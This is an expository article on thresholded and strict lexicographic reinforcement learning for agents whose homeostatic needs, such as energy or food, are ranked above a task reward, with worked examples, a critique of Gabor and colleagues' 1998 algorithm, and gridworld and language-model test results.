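# Ranking an agent's homeostatic needs above its task: thresholded and strict lexicographic reinforcement learning

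## Needs, task reward and what it means to rank them

Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps internal quantities such as body temperature, water and stored energy within narrow limits. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The two subjects meet in agents that must maintain themselves while doing a task, such as a robot that has to keep its battery charged and also collect coins. Extra charge stops being useful beyond a certain point, but another coin is always worth having, and the designer has to decide how to weigh the two. One option is to rank them, so that coins count only once the robot has enough energy.

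### Needs and tasks

A homeostatic need, or need for short, is an internal quantity that the agent must keep within a range. Once the agent has enough of it, more brings no benefit. The set point is the level at which the agent has all it requires, or the middle of the range if any level in the range will do. For example, if a robot's energy should stay between 6 and 14 units, its set point is 10. The threshold is the fixed level at which the need counts as satisfied. If the designer sets the threshold at 6, a robot with 5 units has a shortfall of 1, and a robot with 9 units has no shortfall, although it is still below its set point.

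*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews models of animal motivation that turn a need into a reward. In these models, a drive grows with the distance from the set point, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the drive falls. With a single need, the drive can be the distance itself. For a robot with a set point of 10 units of charge, gaining 3 units from a level of 5 reduces the distance from 5 to 2, so the reward is 3. From a level of 9, the same gain takes the charge to 12 and increases the distance from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1.

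Task reward has no such turning point. The thousandth coin adds as much as the first.

### Returns, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

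The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, one coin at every step for ever is worth 10, and two coins at every step are worth 20. The sum is finite, but nothing in the task fixes how high it can go. The return from a need does have a ceiling. Write d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on for the robot's distance from its set point at successive moments. If the reward is the fall in distance, the return is (d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + …, which regroups into

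d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …).

The total discounted reward can never exceed d₀, the distance at the start. The formula also shows that earning the most reward is the same problem as staying closest to the set point over time. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) proved this equivalence for their model of animal behaviour. The result depends on discounting. At γ = 1, all the distances cancel except the first and last, so how hungry the agent was in between no longer affects the total.

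A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a Markov policy chooses from the current state alone. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking that action and acting well afterwards. The Bellman equation ties each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state and a′ ranges over the actions available there. If an action pays 2 coins and leads to a state whose best action is worth 10, its Q-value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, starts from arbitrary guesses and after each step moves the guess for the action just taken part of the way towards the right-hand side.

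All this works because returns add up. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, stress that the Bellman equation relies on additive returns. They also cite the theorem that an MDP with one reward and additive discounted returns always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and Markov. Once a need has a threshold, neither the Bellman equation nor this theorem is guaranteed to hold.

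### Three plans and two orders

An agent with several objectives receives a list of rewards at each step, one per objective, and so its return and its Q-values are lists too. Lists do not rank themselves. Suppose the robot has three plans for the day, and score each by the energy it has left in the evening and the coins it has collected:

| Plan | Energy | Coins | Energy cut off at 6 | 10 × energy + coins | 20 × energy + coins |
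|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 6 | 91 | 181 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 65 | 125 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 5 | 100 | 150 |

None of the three plans Pareto-dominates another, meaning that none is at least as good as another on both counts and better on one. All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. Choosing among them requires specifying further what matters.

A strict lexicographic order ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words. It compares the first objective and moves to the second only if the plans are exactly equal on the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines a list u as beating a list v if, for some k, the two agree on every entry before the k-th and u is larger on the k-th. With energy first, plan A wins because its energy is 9, against 6 and 5 for the other plans, and the coins don't affect the result.

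The thresholded lexicographic order (TLO) makes the same comparison after cutting each higher objective off at its threshold, so that everything above the threshold counts as equal. In the formulation of Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, there are K objectives, and all but the last have a threshold τ. A list u beats a list v if there is an objective i for which two conditions hold:

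- uⱼ ≥ min(vⱼ, τⱼ) for every objective j that ranks above i;
- min(uᵢ, τᵢ) > min(vᵢ, τᵢ), or simply uᵢ > vᵢ if i is the last objective.

The last objective is not capped, which suits a task reward. For the robot, K is 2 and the energy threshold is 6. Plan B beats plan A at i = 2, since B's energy of 6 is at least min(9, 6) and its 5 coins are more than A's 1. Plan B beats plan C at i = 1, because its energy of 6 is more than C's 5. TLO therefore chooses B. Plan A's three extra units of energy don't affect the choice because they are above the threshold, and plan C's 50 coins cannot make up for being one unit below it.

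A threshold of 6 only guards against too little energy. A designer who also worries about overcharging can rank the negative distance from the set point, −|energy − 10|, and give it a threshold of −4. Every level from 6 to 14 then satisfies the need, and the choice among the three plans stays the same.

An ordinary constraint ("collect as many coins as possible with energy at least 6") would also select B. The two approaches differ when no plan satisfies the constraint. If we replace A and B with a plan D that has energy 3 and 200 coins, the constrained problem has no solution, but TLO still ranks C above D because C's energy of 5 is closer to the threshold. With several needs, TLO also specifies which to serve first, which an unordered set of constraints does not.

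A learning agent has no table of finished plans to compare, so it must apply the cut to its Q-values. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) does this by replacing each Q-value with min(τ, Q), where τ is the minimum admissible value. The threshold then applies to an expected return, which matches the battery level only if the designer has built the reward that way. The cut also breaks additivity. With a threshold of 6, two charges of 4 units give min(6, 4 + 4) = 6 if the agent adds them before cutting, but 4 + 4 = 8 if it cuts each one first. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the Bellman equation does not hold under TLO, and that Q-learning adapted to TLO loses the guarantees of the original algorithm.

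### What a weighted sum cannot do

The common alternative to ranking the objectives is a weighted sum, which scores each plan by w × energy + coins and selects the plan with the highest score. Weighting the rewards has the advantage of producing an ordinary MDP with a single reward, so every standard algorithm applies. Tercan and Prabhu grant that it can be the preferred method when all the objectives can be converted into money.

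For the three plans, A scores 9w + 1, B scores 6w + 5 and C scores 5w + 50. C scores highest when w is below 12.25, and A does when w is above it. B never scores highest, because it beats C only when w is above 45 and beats A only when w is below 4/3. At w = 12.25, A and C both score 111.25 and B scores 78.5.

If the plans are plotted as points, with energy on one axis and coins on the other, a weighted sum can only select points on the outer edge of the set, which Roijers and colleagues call the convex hull. At B's energy of 6, the straight line from A to C passes through 37.75 coins. B has only 5, so it lies inside the edge and no weighted sum can select it. Roijers and colleagues give a parallel case from mining. One site has only the first of two minerals, another has only the second, and a third has both but in smaller amounts. An owner may well prefer the mixed site, to keep different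 clients content, but there may be no pair of prices that makes it the best choice.

In a process with many states, the weights can also fail because the lexicographic policy places conflicting requirements on them. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) constructs a four-state problem where this happens and no single setting of the weights reproduces the policy.

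Part of the problem is the linear scoring of energy rather than the weighting. If energy is capped at 6 before it is weighted, plans A, B and C score 6w + 1, 6w + 5 and 5w + 50, and B wins for every w above 45. Choosing w is still difficult when the task reward has no upper limit, because the designer has to fix w before knowing how many coins the agent will find. At w = 50, for example, C would overtake B if it offered more than 55 coins. TLO in effect makes the weight infinite, so no number of coins can make up for an energy shortfall.

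A practical reason to rank objectives instead of weighting them is that it is easier to say energy comes before coins than to say how many coins a unit of energy is worth. Tercan and Prabhu note that objectives often come in units that nobody knows how to convert, such as time, money and carbon emissions. In *LPPG-RL*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe that without a ranking, practitioners who know their priorities in advance must assign extreme weights by hand and search through the resulting policies, with no guarantee that the higher-priority objectives are met.

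There is also a theoretical reason to prefer an order. For a fixed list of plans, a large enough weight will mimic a strict order, as any w above 12.25 does here by choosing A. But no single number can represent a strict order over all possible values when chance is involved. Shakerinava and colleagues trace this to the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which requires that if p is better than q and q better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Under a strict order, A beats B and B beats C. Suppose the robot follows A with probability α and C otherwise, so that its expected energy is 5 + 4α. Below α = 0.25, that is less than 6 and the gamble loses to B. At exactly 0.25, the energies tie and the gamble wins with 37.75 expected coins against 5. Above 0.25, it wins on energy. The robot is never indifferent between the gamble and B, so its preferences violate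 continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences which satisfy the other axioms but not continuity form a strict lexicographic order over lists of utilities.

TLO falls outside that theorem if the threshold applies to expected values. TLO prefers B to A. But an even gamble between A and C has an expected energy of 7, which meets the threshold, while an even gamble between B and C has an expected energy of 5.5, which does not. Mixing in C therefore reverses the preference, which violates the independence axiom, one of the axioms Hausner kept. A's surplus energy has no value when A is certain, but in the gamble it offsets C's shortfall. This is an awkward property for a need, because a robot that averages 7 still ends half its days at 5.

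### Why a strict order almost never reaches the task

Under a strict order, the coins matter only when two options tie exactly on energy. Such ties occur when the first objective takes few values. Shakerinava and colleagues give an example in which an agent must choose between going left and right. From one state, the left path is safer, so the agent takes it despite a high reward on the right. From another, both paths are equally safe, so the agent goes for the reward.

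Energy is a continuous quantity, so two actions almost never tie on it. Suppose the robot can leave its charger at any moment, and each minute there costs it coins. As long as another minute adds a thousandth of a unit of energy, the strict order keeps it plugged in, however many coins it loses. Learning makes this worse, because the agent has only estimates of its Q-values. The estimates for two equally good actions may be 8.998 and 9.001, and the strict order then chooses between them based on noise. Wray and colleagues say a strict order may be "too rigid", since it rules out accepting a minimal risk even for a large saving in cost.

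Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari introduced the first learning algorithm for TLO in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998). They pointed out that a lower criterion is useful only if several solutions are optimal under the main criterion, and that cutting the main criterion off at a critical amount is one way to create such solutions.

The other way is to allow slack. Wray and colleagues let a higher objective fall by up to a fixed amount below its best attainable value if this improves a lower objective. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies the same idea to individual actions. The planner keeps every action within a small ε of the best on the first objective, then considers only those actions for the second. A tiny ε only restores ties lost to rounding and noise, but a larger one lets the agent meet its needs less well in order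 to do better at the task.

Tercan and Prabhu use a journey to illustrate the difference between a threshold and a slack. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" is a threshold, and "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" is a slack. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes, the slack allows 24. If it takes 40, the slack allows 48, and the 30-minute threshold can't be met.

For the robot's three plans, a slack of 3 happens to give the same result as the threshold of 6. The best plan for energy leaves 9 units, so any plan that leaves at least 6 is allowed, and B wins on coins. A slack of 2 would allow only A, and a slack of 4 would also allow C. The slack and the threshold no longer match when the surroundings change. On a site where the best plan leaves 13 units, a slack of 3 requires 10, so the robot keeps charging when it could be collecting coins. On a poor site where the best plan leaves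 7, the same slack requires only 4, which is 2 below the threshold. That seems wrong for a need, because a body does not require less when food is scarce.

Qiu and colleagues criticize threshold-based methods for requiring prior knowledge of the scale of the rewards and repeated tuning. For a need, the designer may at least have a physical quantity on which to base the threshold. Gabor and colleagues, for example, set theirs at the amount of food per unit of time that keeps an animal alive.

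## The hungry ass: the first thresholded lexicographic Q-learning

Gabor and colleagues begin their 1998 paper with an ass standing midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, somebody may steal the food from the other. The ass does not want to lose either, so it never moves and eventually dies. They call it Leibniz's ass, but it is better known as Buridan's.

The ass needs to eat, and its task is to guard the plates. The paper's solution, the "watchmen's compromise", ranks the need first. The ass should keep thefts as rare as possible, provided it eats often enough to stay alive.

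### The ass as a decision problem

The ass can be in the middle, at the left plate or at the right plate, and each plate can be full or empty, which makes 12 states. The ass can move left, move right or stay. If it stays at a full plate, it eats the food and empties the plate. If it stays at an empty plate, new food may appear there. While it stays at one plate, the other may lose its food. In the middle, it guards both plates, so neither can lose its food, but it can't eat.

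Let Rₜ be the food the ass eats at step t, and let Sₜ be 1 if a plate loses its food to a thief at that step and 0 otherwise. The compromise minimises the long-run average of S while keeping the long-run average of R at or above a critical rate. Gabor and colleagues then replace the averages with discounted returns:

minimise S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …

subject to R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … ≥ τ, where τ = critical rate ÷ (1 − γ).

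In the paper, a plateful counts as 1 unit. As an example, suppose it counts as 2, the ass needs 0.5 units per step, and γ is 0.9. The threshold τ is then 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5.

The paper notes that the two versions have similar solutions when γ is close enough to 1. At 0.9 they can differ a lot. An ass that eats at steps 0, 2, 4 and 6 and then never again has a discounted food return of almost 6, which meets the threshold, although its long-run average is zero. Applying the threshold from every state the ass reaches, not only from the start, rules this out. This ass then fails because it can expect no more food after its fourth meal.

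Gabor and colleagues compare policies state by state. Geibel (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, points out that this is stricter than constraining only the starting states, so their method will generally find policies that satisfy the constraint but are not optimal. The stricter requirement seems better for an animal that has to stay alive.

### Cutting the food return

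To turn the constraint into a ranking, Gabor and colleagues give each policy two values in each state, first the expected food return, cut off at τ, and second the expected discounted number of thefts. They then rank policies by TLO, with fewer thefts counting as better. They expect the number of thefts to decide the ranking often, because many policies will tie at exactly τ.

They mention Asimov's laws of robotics as another ranking of this kind. In their version a robot must defend human beings, then itself, and only then serve people, so the robot's own need again comes before its task. (Asimov's original laws put obedience before self-preservation.)

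A learning algorithm also needs to calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Write V(s) for the uncut food return from state s under some policy, and r for the expected food at the present step. Because food is never negative, the following is exact:

min(τ, V(s)) = min( τ, r + min(τ, γ × expected V(s′)) ).

If the future alone is worth τ or more, the total is too, so the inner cut does no harm. But the right-hand side contains the uncut V(s′), and an algorithm that stores only cut values doesn't have it. Gabor and colleagues therefore put the cut value in its place and define a new quantity V̂ by

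V̂(s) = min( τ, r + min(τ, γ × expected V̂(s′)) ).

V̂ never exceeds the true cut value, so if V̂(s) equals τ, the policy does feed the ass from state s. The reverse does not hold, and the authors concede that this approximation may lose the optimal solutions to the original problem. This part of the paper dates from a 2004 revision, in which they thank Geibel for finding a flaw in the original step from the constrained problem to the unconstrained one.

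### Choosing an action and learning from it

The algorithm chooses an action by narrowing the set of candidates one objective at a time. A₀ is the set of all actions available in a state. A₁ contains the actions in A₀ with the highest Q-value for the first objective, A₂ those in A₁ with the highest Q-value for the second, and so on.

The ass has only two objectives, so a robot with three shows the process better. It has two needs, energy with a threshold of 5 and coolant with a threshold of 3, and its task is to collect coins. In some state its stored Q-values, already cut at the thresholds, are these:

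| Action | Energy | Coolant | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charger | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow charger | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Solar panel | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Mine | 4.5 | 3 | 60 |

The highest energy value is 5, so the robot rules out the mine despite its 60 coins. The highest coolant value among the other three is 3, so the robot rules out the fast charger. It then chooses the solar panel over the slow charger because the panel gives 9 coins and the charger gives 4.

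This procedure works even if no action reaches the threshold. If the four energy values were 4.8, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.5, only the first action would remain after the first round, and coolant and coins would have no influence. When every action falls below a need's threshold, the agent treats that need as it would in a strict lexicographic order. In the pseudocode in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan, 2022), the agent also takes a random action with a small probability ε to keep exploring.

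After each step the agent updates one Q-value per objective. For objective i it moves the stored value part of the way towards

min( τᵢ, rᵢ + γ × the largest Qᵢ(s′, a′) among the actions a′ in Aᵢ₋₁ ),

where Aᵢ₋₁ is the narrowed set in the next state s′. The last objective has no cut.

Suppose the robot has just gained 1 unit of energy, no coolant and 3 coins, and has arrived in the state in the table. The target for energy is min(5, 1 + 0.9 × 5) = 5. For coolant it is min(3, 0 + 0.9 × 3) = 2.7. For coins it is 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 11.1, because only the slow charger and the solar panel remained after both earlier rounds, and the solar panel has the higher coin value. If the robot had used the largest coin value over all four actions, the target would have been 3 + 0.9 × 60 = 57, which includes coins from a mine it will not visit. Gabor and colleagues warn against this error.

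Sources differ on who invented thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ). The 1998 paper gives the cut recursion and the Q-learning update for ordered objectives in separate places, and does not use the name TLQ. Tercan credits the 1998 paper with the algorithm. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making in multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2022) credits it only with the thresholded order, and says that Vamplew and colleagues combined that order with Q-learning in 2011.

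### How the recursion loses good policies

To see what the approximation costs, go back to the ass with τ = 5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose that an empty plate refills with probability 5/9 at each step the ass waits beside it. Let f be the food return from standing at a full plate, and e the return from standing at an empty one. If the ass stays put and eats whenever it can, then

f = 2 + 0.9e

e = 0.9 × (5/9 × f + 4/9 × e),

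which gives f = 8 and e = 6.67. This is also the most food it can get, since crossing to the other plate takes too long. From the middle, with both plates full, walking to a plate brings no food at once and leads to a state worth 8. The true value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

The recursion gives a different answer because it caps the 8 at 5 before discounting, which gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. This is below the threshold of 5, so the recursion counts the need as unmet, although the ass will eat well over the required amount.

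| Situation | True food return | True return, cut at 5 | Recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a full plate | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| At an empty plate | 6.67 | 5 | 4.17 |
| In the middle, both plates full | 7.2 | 5 | 4.5 |

The order of the two operations causes the error. If the value is cut at 5 and then multiplied by 0.9, the future can contribute at most 4.5, so an action has to bring at least 0.5 units immediately to make up the difference, which is exactly the critical rate. Choosing a γ closer to 1 doesn't close the gap, because at 0.99 the threshold is 50 and the future can contribute at most 49.5.

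This is a problem for the paper's own example. In any state, at most one action, staying at a full plate, brings the ass food immediately. At most one action can therefore reach the threshold, so thresholding never produces the ties that were supposed to let thefts decide between actions. Thefts matter only when two actions have exactly the same value below the threshold, such as the two directions from the middle when both plates are full. In the worked example, the ass walks to a full plate and never leaves it. It eats 2 units every 2.8 steps on average, or 0.71 per step, but needs only 0.5, so it could have given up some food to spend time guarding.

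One way to do so is to wait in the middle with probability 0.8 at each step before walking to a plate. The recursion rules out this policy, even though its food return from the middle is 5.14, which still meets the threshold, and its expected discounted number of thefts is 29% lower.

The error is on the cautious side, which helps in one respect. Suppose the agent had the exact food values and capped only those at 5. Waiting in the middle for one step before going to eat is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, and going at once is worth 7.2. Both exceed 5, so they tie, and the ass waits because waiting exposes no plate to thieves. At the next step it is in the same state and makes the same choice. It starves like Leibniz's ass, because each time it values waiting as if it would go to eat at the next step. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that policies selected by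 capping the exact values can be arbitrarily bad, even when a satisfactory policy exists. Under the recursion, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 and going is worth 4.5, so the ass goes.

*gTLO* (2022) describes later versions of TLQ that store uncut Q-values and apply the cut only when choosing an action. This removes the underestimate, but the agent could still wait forever. Geibel suggests a simpler repair that keeps the recursion but sets its cut above the real threshold. With a cut of 6, the three situations in the table have values of 6, 5 and 5.4, which all meet the real threshold of 5. He finds a suitable cut by trial and error.

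He also tested the recursion on randomly generated problems with 2 to 50 states, against three other methods. It did "quite well", but its results were less stable than those of a weighted sum or linear programming, and its trade-offs between reward and constraint were worse. These problems set a limit on costs, whereas Gabor and colleagues designed the recursion for problems that require a minimum gain, such as food. Geibel left open how well it performs on problems of that kind.

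Chance makes the underestimate worse, because TLQ cuts each outcome's value off at the threshold before averaging. Suppose an action brings 2 units of food or none, with equal probability, and leads to a state stored at 5. Before the cut, the two outcomes are worth 6.5 and 4.5, and their average of 5.5 meets the threshold. After the cut, they are worth 5 and 4.5, and their average of 4.75 falls short. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* identifies this bias as a separate problem from the one in the recursion. On a larger map, the underestimate affects every state more than one step from food.

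### What the theorem proves

Gabor and colleagues prove a general theorem for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where values are lists ranked by a fixed order. A policy is greedy if in every state it takes the action that looks best given the values of the next states. Under the theorem's conditions, the values that solve the Bellman equation for the chosen order are the best that any deterministic Markov policy can achieve, and a greedy policy achieves them from every state. The theorem also justifies policy improvement, which repeatedly replaces a policy with one that looks better one step ahead.

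Some of the conditions concern the order itself. It must rank every pair of lists, every bounded set of lists must have a least upper bound, and if a sequence of lists keeps rising, its limit must rank at least as high as its first member. The lexicographic order satisfies these. Other conditions concern how values pass from one state to the previous one:

- for a fixed policy, repeated updating must shrink the differences between any two sets of starting values;
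- repeated updating with the best action at each step must converge to a single solution;
- updating must be monotone, which means that if one set of next-state values ranks at least as high as another in every state, it must still do so after the update.

The usual convergence proof fails for ordered objectives because it requires that a small change in the values cause only a small change in their maximum. Under a lexicographic order, the better of (5, 0) and (4.999, 100) is (5, 0), but raising 4.999 to 5.001 makes the second entry of the maximum jump from 0 to 100. Gabor and colleagues instead treat the objectives one after another. The first is an ordinary problem with one reward, so its values converge. The set of actions that are best for it then stops changing, and the second objective becomes an ordinary problem restricted to those actions. They apply the same argument to Q-learning.

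The middle step of this argument looks less secure than the rest. If the estimates for two actions approach the same value without ever being exactly equal, the set of best actions may never include both. Cutting estimates off at the threshold makes them exactly equal when both rise past it, but doesn't help when they stay below it.

The cut breaks the third condition, although Gabor and colleagues conclude from the convergence argument that the ass falls within the theorem. Suppose the ass eats 2 units now and then has two ways to continue, one worth 5 units of food with 3 thefts and the other worth 4 units with no thefts. From the next state, the first is better because the second falls short of the threshold of 5. From the present state, the food returns are 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. The cut reduces both to 5, so the second is better because it has no thefts. The best plan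 from the present state therefore requires a choice that is wrong from the next state, and there may be no single Markov policy that is best from both.

A strict order does not have this problem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, for finite problems that satisfy one further assumption, that a single deterministic Markov policy is optimal from every starting state. They contrast this with constrained problems, where the best policy may have to randomise, as the ass does when it waits with probability 0.8, and may depend on where the agent starts. Adding a threshold to a need brings some of that difficulty back into the lexicographic setting. For the ass, the recursion still gives the weaker guarantee that a policy with a recursive value of τ provides enough food.

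### The experiments

Gabor and colleagues tested their approach on tic-tac-toe, not on the ass. The first objective was to win, or at least draw, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second was to finish quickly, with a reward that counted the steps. Because a game has only three possible results, exact ties on the first objective occur easily without a threshold.

Instead of Q-learning, the authors used adaptive real-time dynamic programming (ARTDP), which builds a model of the game as it plays. A player has to prepare for the opponent's best reply, and the version of Q-learning for such worst-case problems starts with estimates that are too high and only lowers them. This fails with ordered objectives. While the estimates for the first objective are still settling, the agent may be considering the wrong set of actions for the second, and if an estimate falls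 too low as a result, it can't rise again. The authors compared ordinary ARTDP, whose only objective was winning, with a multi-criteria version, MC-ARTDP, which had both objectives.

Both versions always took the action that looked best and always moved first. They trained against five opponents, ranging from a perfect player to one that moved entirely at random. Afterwards the authors searched all the games that could arise and measured the share of final positions in which the learner had not lost:

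| Randomness of the opponent | ARTDP | MC-ARTDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect play) | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 1 |
| 1 (entirely random) | 0.74 | 1 |

MC-ARTDP also won faster against the four opponents that made random moves, in about 3.3 steps on average compared with about 4.2.

Adding a lower-ranked objective made the learner better at the higher-ranked one, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to exploration. They had set the initial step counts to zero, so untried moves appeared to end the game sooner than familiar ones, and the learner tried more of them. To check this, they gave ordinary ARTDP two standard exploration methods, and its results became comparable. The advantage therefore came from the second objective's initial values, and an ordinary learner could get it by other means. During training, MC-ARTDP learned slightly more slowly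 than ordinary ARTDP at first against both plotted opponents, then overtook it. Gabor and colleagues called for more experiments to confirm this.

The experiments show that a learner can handle two ranked objectives in a small game, but they don't test the cut at a critical amount. As Tercan notes, they did not use TLQ. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making in multi-objective reinforcement learning* reports that when Vamplew and colleagues tested TLQ in 2011, it reached a Pareto-optimal solution in fewer episodes than Q-learning with a weighted sum.

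## Food and water before gold: a gridworld with needs that run down

The ass in Gabor and colleagues' paper has to eat a certain amount per step, but nothing in its state records how hungry it is. Most needs are levels that fall with use. A robot can charge its battery fully and still have to come back an hour later, and an animal can eat too much as well as too little. Pihlakas (2025), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of small test environments with needs of this kind, two of which also contain gold. (Joel Pyykkö was a co-author of the first four versions of the paper.)

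### The environments

The environments are gridworlds, maps of square tiles on which an agent moves. They extend AI Safety Gridworlds, a test suite that DeepMind published in 2017. In the published experiments, the agent could move within an area of 5 × 5 tiles surrounded by a wall.

The agent has a food level and a drink level, and it can observe both. Each need produces three separate scores:

- a positive score for eating or drinking;
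- a negative score, called deficiency, when the level is below a lower threshold;
- a negative score, called oversatiation, when the level is above an upper threshold.

Food and drink together therefore give six scores. One environment adds gold coins, which bring a seventh score with no upper limit, and another adds both gold and silver. Pihlakas stresses that eating does not make up for a lack of drink, and that the potentially infinite score from coins should not dominate the needs. In the environment with silver, the agent should also collect both metals, not just the one easier to reach.

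This last requirement doesn't fit TLO as it stands, because TLO has only one place for an objective without a threshold, and silver would almost never count if it ranked below gold. The designer can combine gold and silver into one task reward with diminishing returns. If the reward is √gold + √silver, for example, 16 gold coins give a reward of 4, while 8 of each metal give about 5.7.

### Soft constraints and TLO

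Pihlakas compares the needs, which the paper classes as safety objectives, to the constraints in combinatorial optimisation (the search for the best of a finite number of arrangements), and the coins to the function being maximised. The paper connects this view to a 2021 proposal by Vamplew and colleagues, who use TLO to put safety objectives ahead of performance objectives until the safety objectives reach their thresholds.

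Pihlakas, however, regards most safety objectives as soft constraints, which an agent may trade off "up to a point, but not too much". The weight of a need should grow exponentially as its level moves further out of range. An agent could then accept a small shortfall for enough gold, but not a large one. Some safety objectives can be hard constraints relative to performance and still be traded off against one another.

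TLO is stricter on both counts. An agent using it accepts no shortfall of food to get more gold, and if food ranks above water, one unit of missing food outweighs any amount of missing water. Pihlakas wants the agent to balance food and water, which calls for combining the needs smoothly instead of ranking them.

### How trained agents scored

Pihlakas tested three standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C, each with three types of neural network. Pihlakas trained them for about a million steps in each of 100 trials, then tested them on 100 episodes of 400 steps. For comparison, Pihlakas also ran an agent that acted at random and one that followed handwritten rules meant to show roughly the best achievable score. The language model GPT-4o-mini had one training episode and one test episode per environment. It received observations as text and received rewards only during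 training.

The table gives average scores on maps whose layout changed between episodes. For each learning algorithm, it shows the best of the three networks.

| Environment | Random | DQN | PPO | A2C | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food with no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 9.46 | 0.62 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food as a need | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.29 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
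| Food and drink | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −184.54 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Food, drink and gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −182.92 | −183.06 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
| Food, drink, gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −182.58 | −183.18 | −167.60 | 16.82 |

The first two rows are the most informative. DQN and GPT-4o-mini score as well as the handwritten rules when more food is always better, so they can find food. Once food becomes a need, they do about as badly as a random agent. A2C hardly manages the first task on changing maps, so we can learn little about needs from its poor results on the others.

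A fixed map helped only a little. DQN was the best learner in all four environments with needs, scoring −72.91 with food alone and −164.60 with food, drink and gold. The handwritten rules scored above 8 in all four, so the needs can be met.

Adding gold raised GPT-4o-mini's score by about 16 points, but the score stayed far below zero. The model may have collected coins while neglecting its needs, which ranking is supposed to prevent. However, one test episode per environment is weak evidence, and in the environments with coins the message history exceeded the model's context window, so the oldest messages dropped out.

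None of the agents used TLO. DQN, PPO and A2C in their standard form learn from a single reward, so these results show that ordinary learners have trouble meeting such needs, but they don't test whether a ranking would help. Averages can also obscure rare failures. In some cases, Pihlakas saw DQN perform well in 95% of trials and fail badly in the other 5%.

### Language models that eat too much

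In the gridworld, an agent has to find food before it can eat. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removes the map to test whether language models can regulate a need when they don't have to search for food. At each step, the model receives its current level and replies with the number of units to consume from an unlimited supply. The level then changes by that amount plus a random number, between −5 and 3 in the version with one need.

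The model gets 1 point for each unit it consumes. There is no penalty while its level is within 10 units of the target. Outside that band, the penalty is 10 times the distance from the target, so a level 11 units above the target incurs a penalty of 110 points. The model receives these scores separately, along with the full history of its earlier steps.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in ten trials of 100 steps each. With one need, both models mostly kept the level near the target. With two independent needs, both often drove one level far past its target, usually after a period of sensible behaviour. In one trial, GPT-4o mini was still regulating both needs well at step 41. It then kept consuming for the second need although the level was too high, and by step 96 the level was 232 units above the target. In another trial, it increased its portions by 5 units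 at most steps until it was consuming 325 units at a time and the level was 10,984 units above the target. By the paper's formula, this earned 325 points for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000.

The needs didn't compete for anything, so scarcity can't explain these failures. When a level is too high, the only remedy is to consume nothing and wait for it to fall. The models did this with one need but often failed with two. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible causes but did not test them. These include a tendency of the models to copy their own recent actions, and training methods that simply add rewards together.

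A related test resembles the choice between gold and silver. The model can collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goals with diminishing returns, and it incurs a penalty if the totals diverge. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its units into the first goal from step 11 on and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. By the end, 10 more units of the first goal earned about 0.9 points, while 10 units of the second would have earned 6.3. A hint in the prompt that balance is beneficial improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

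The paper describes patterns and examples but gives no failure rates, and some trials went well throughout. Both models are small and date from 2024, so larger or newer ones may do better. The tests also have no task reward ranked below the needs. But they show that giving a model a separate score for each need is not enough to make it meet them all.

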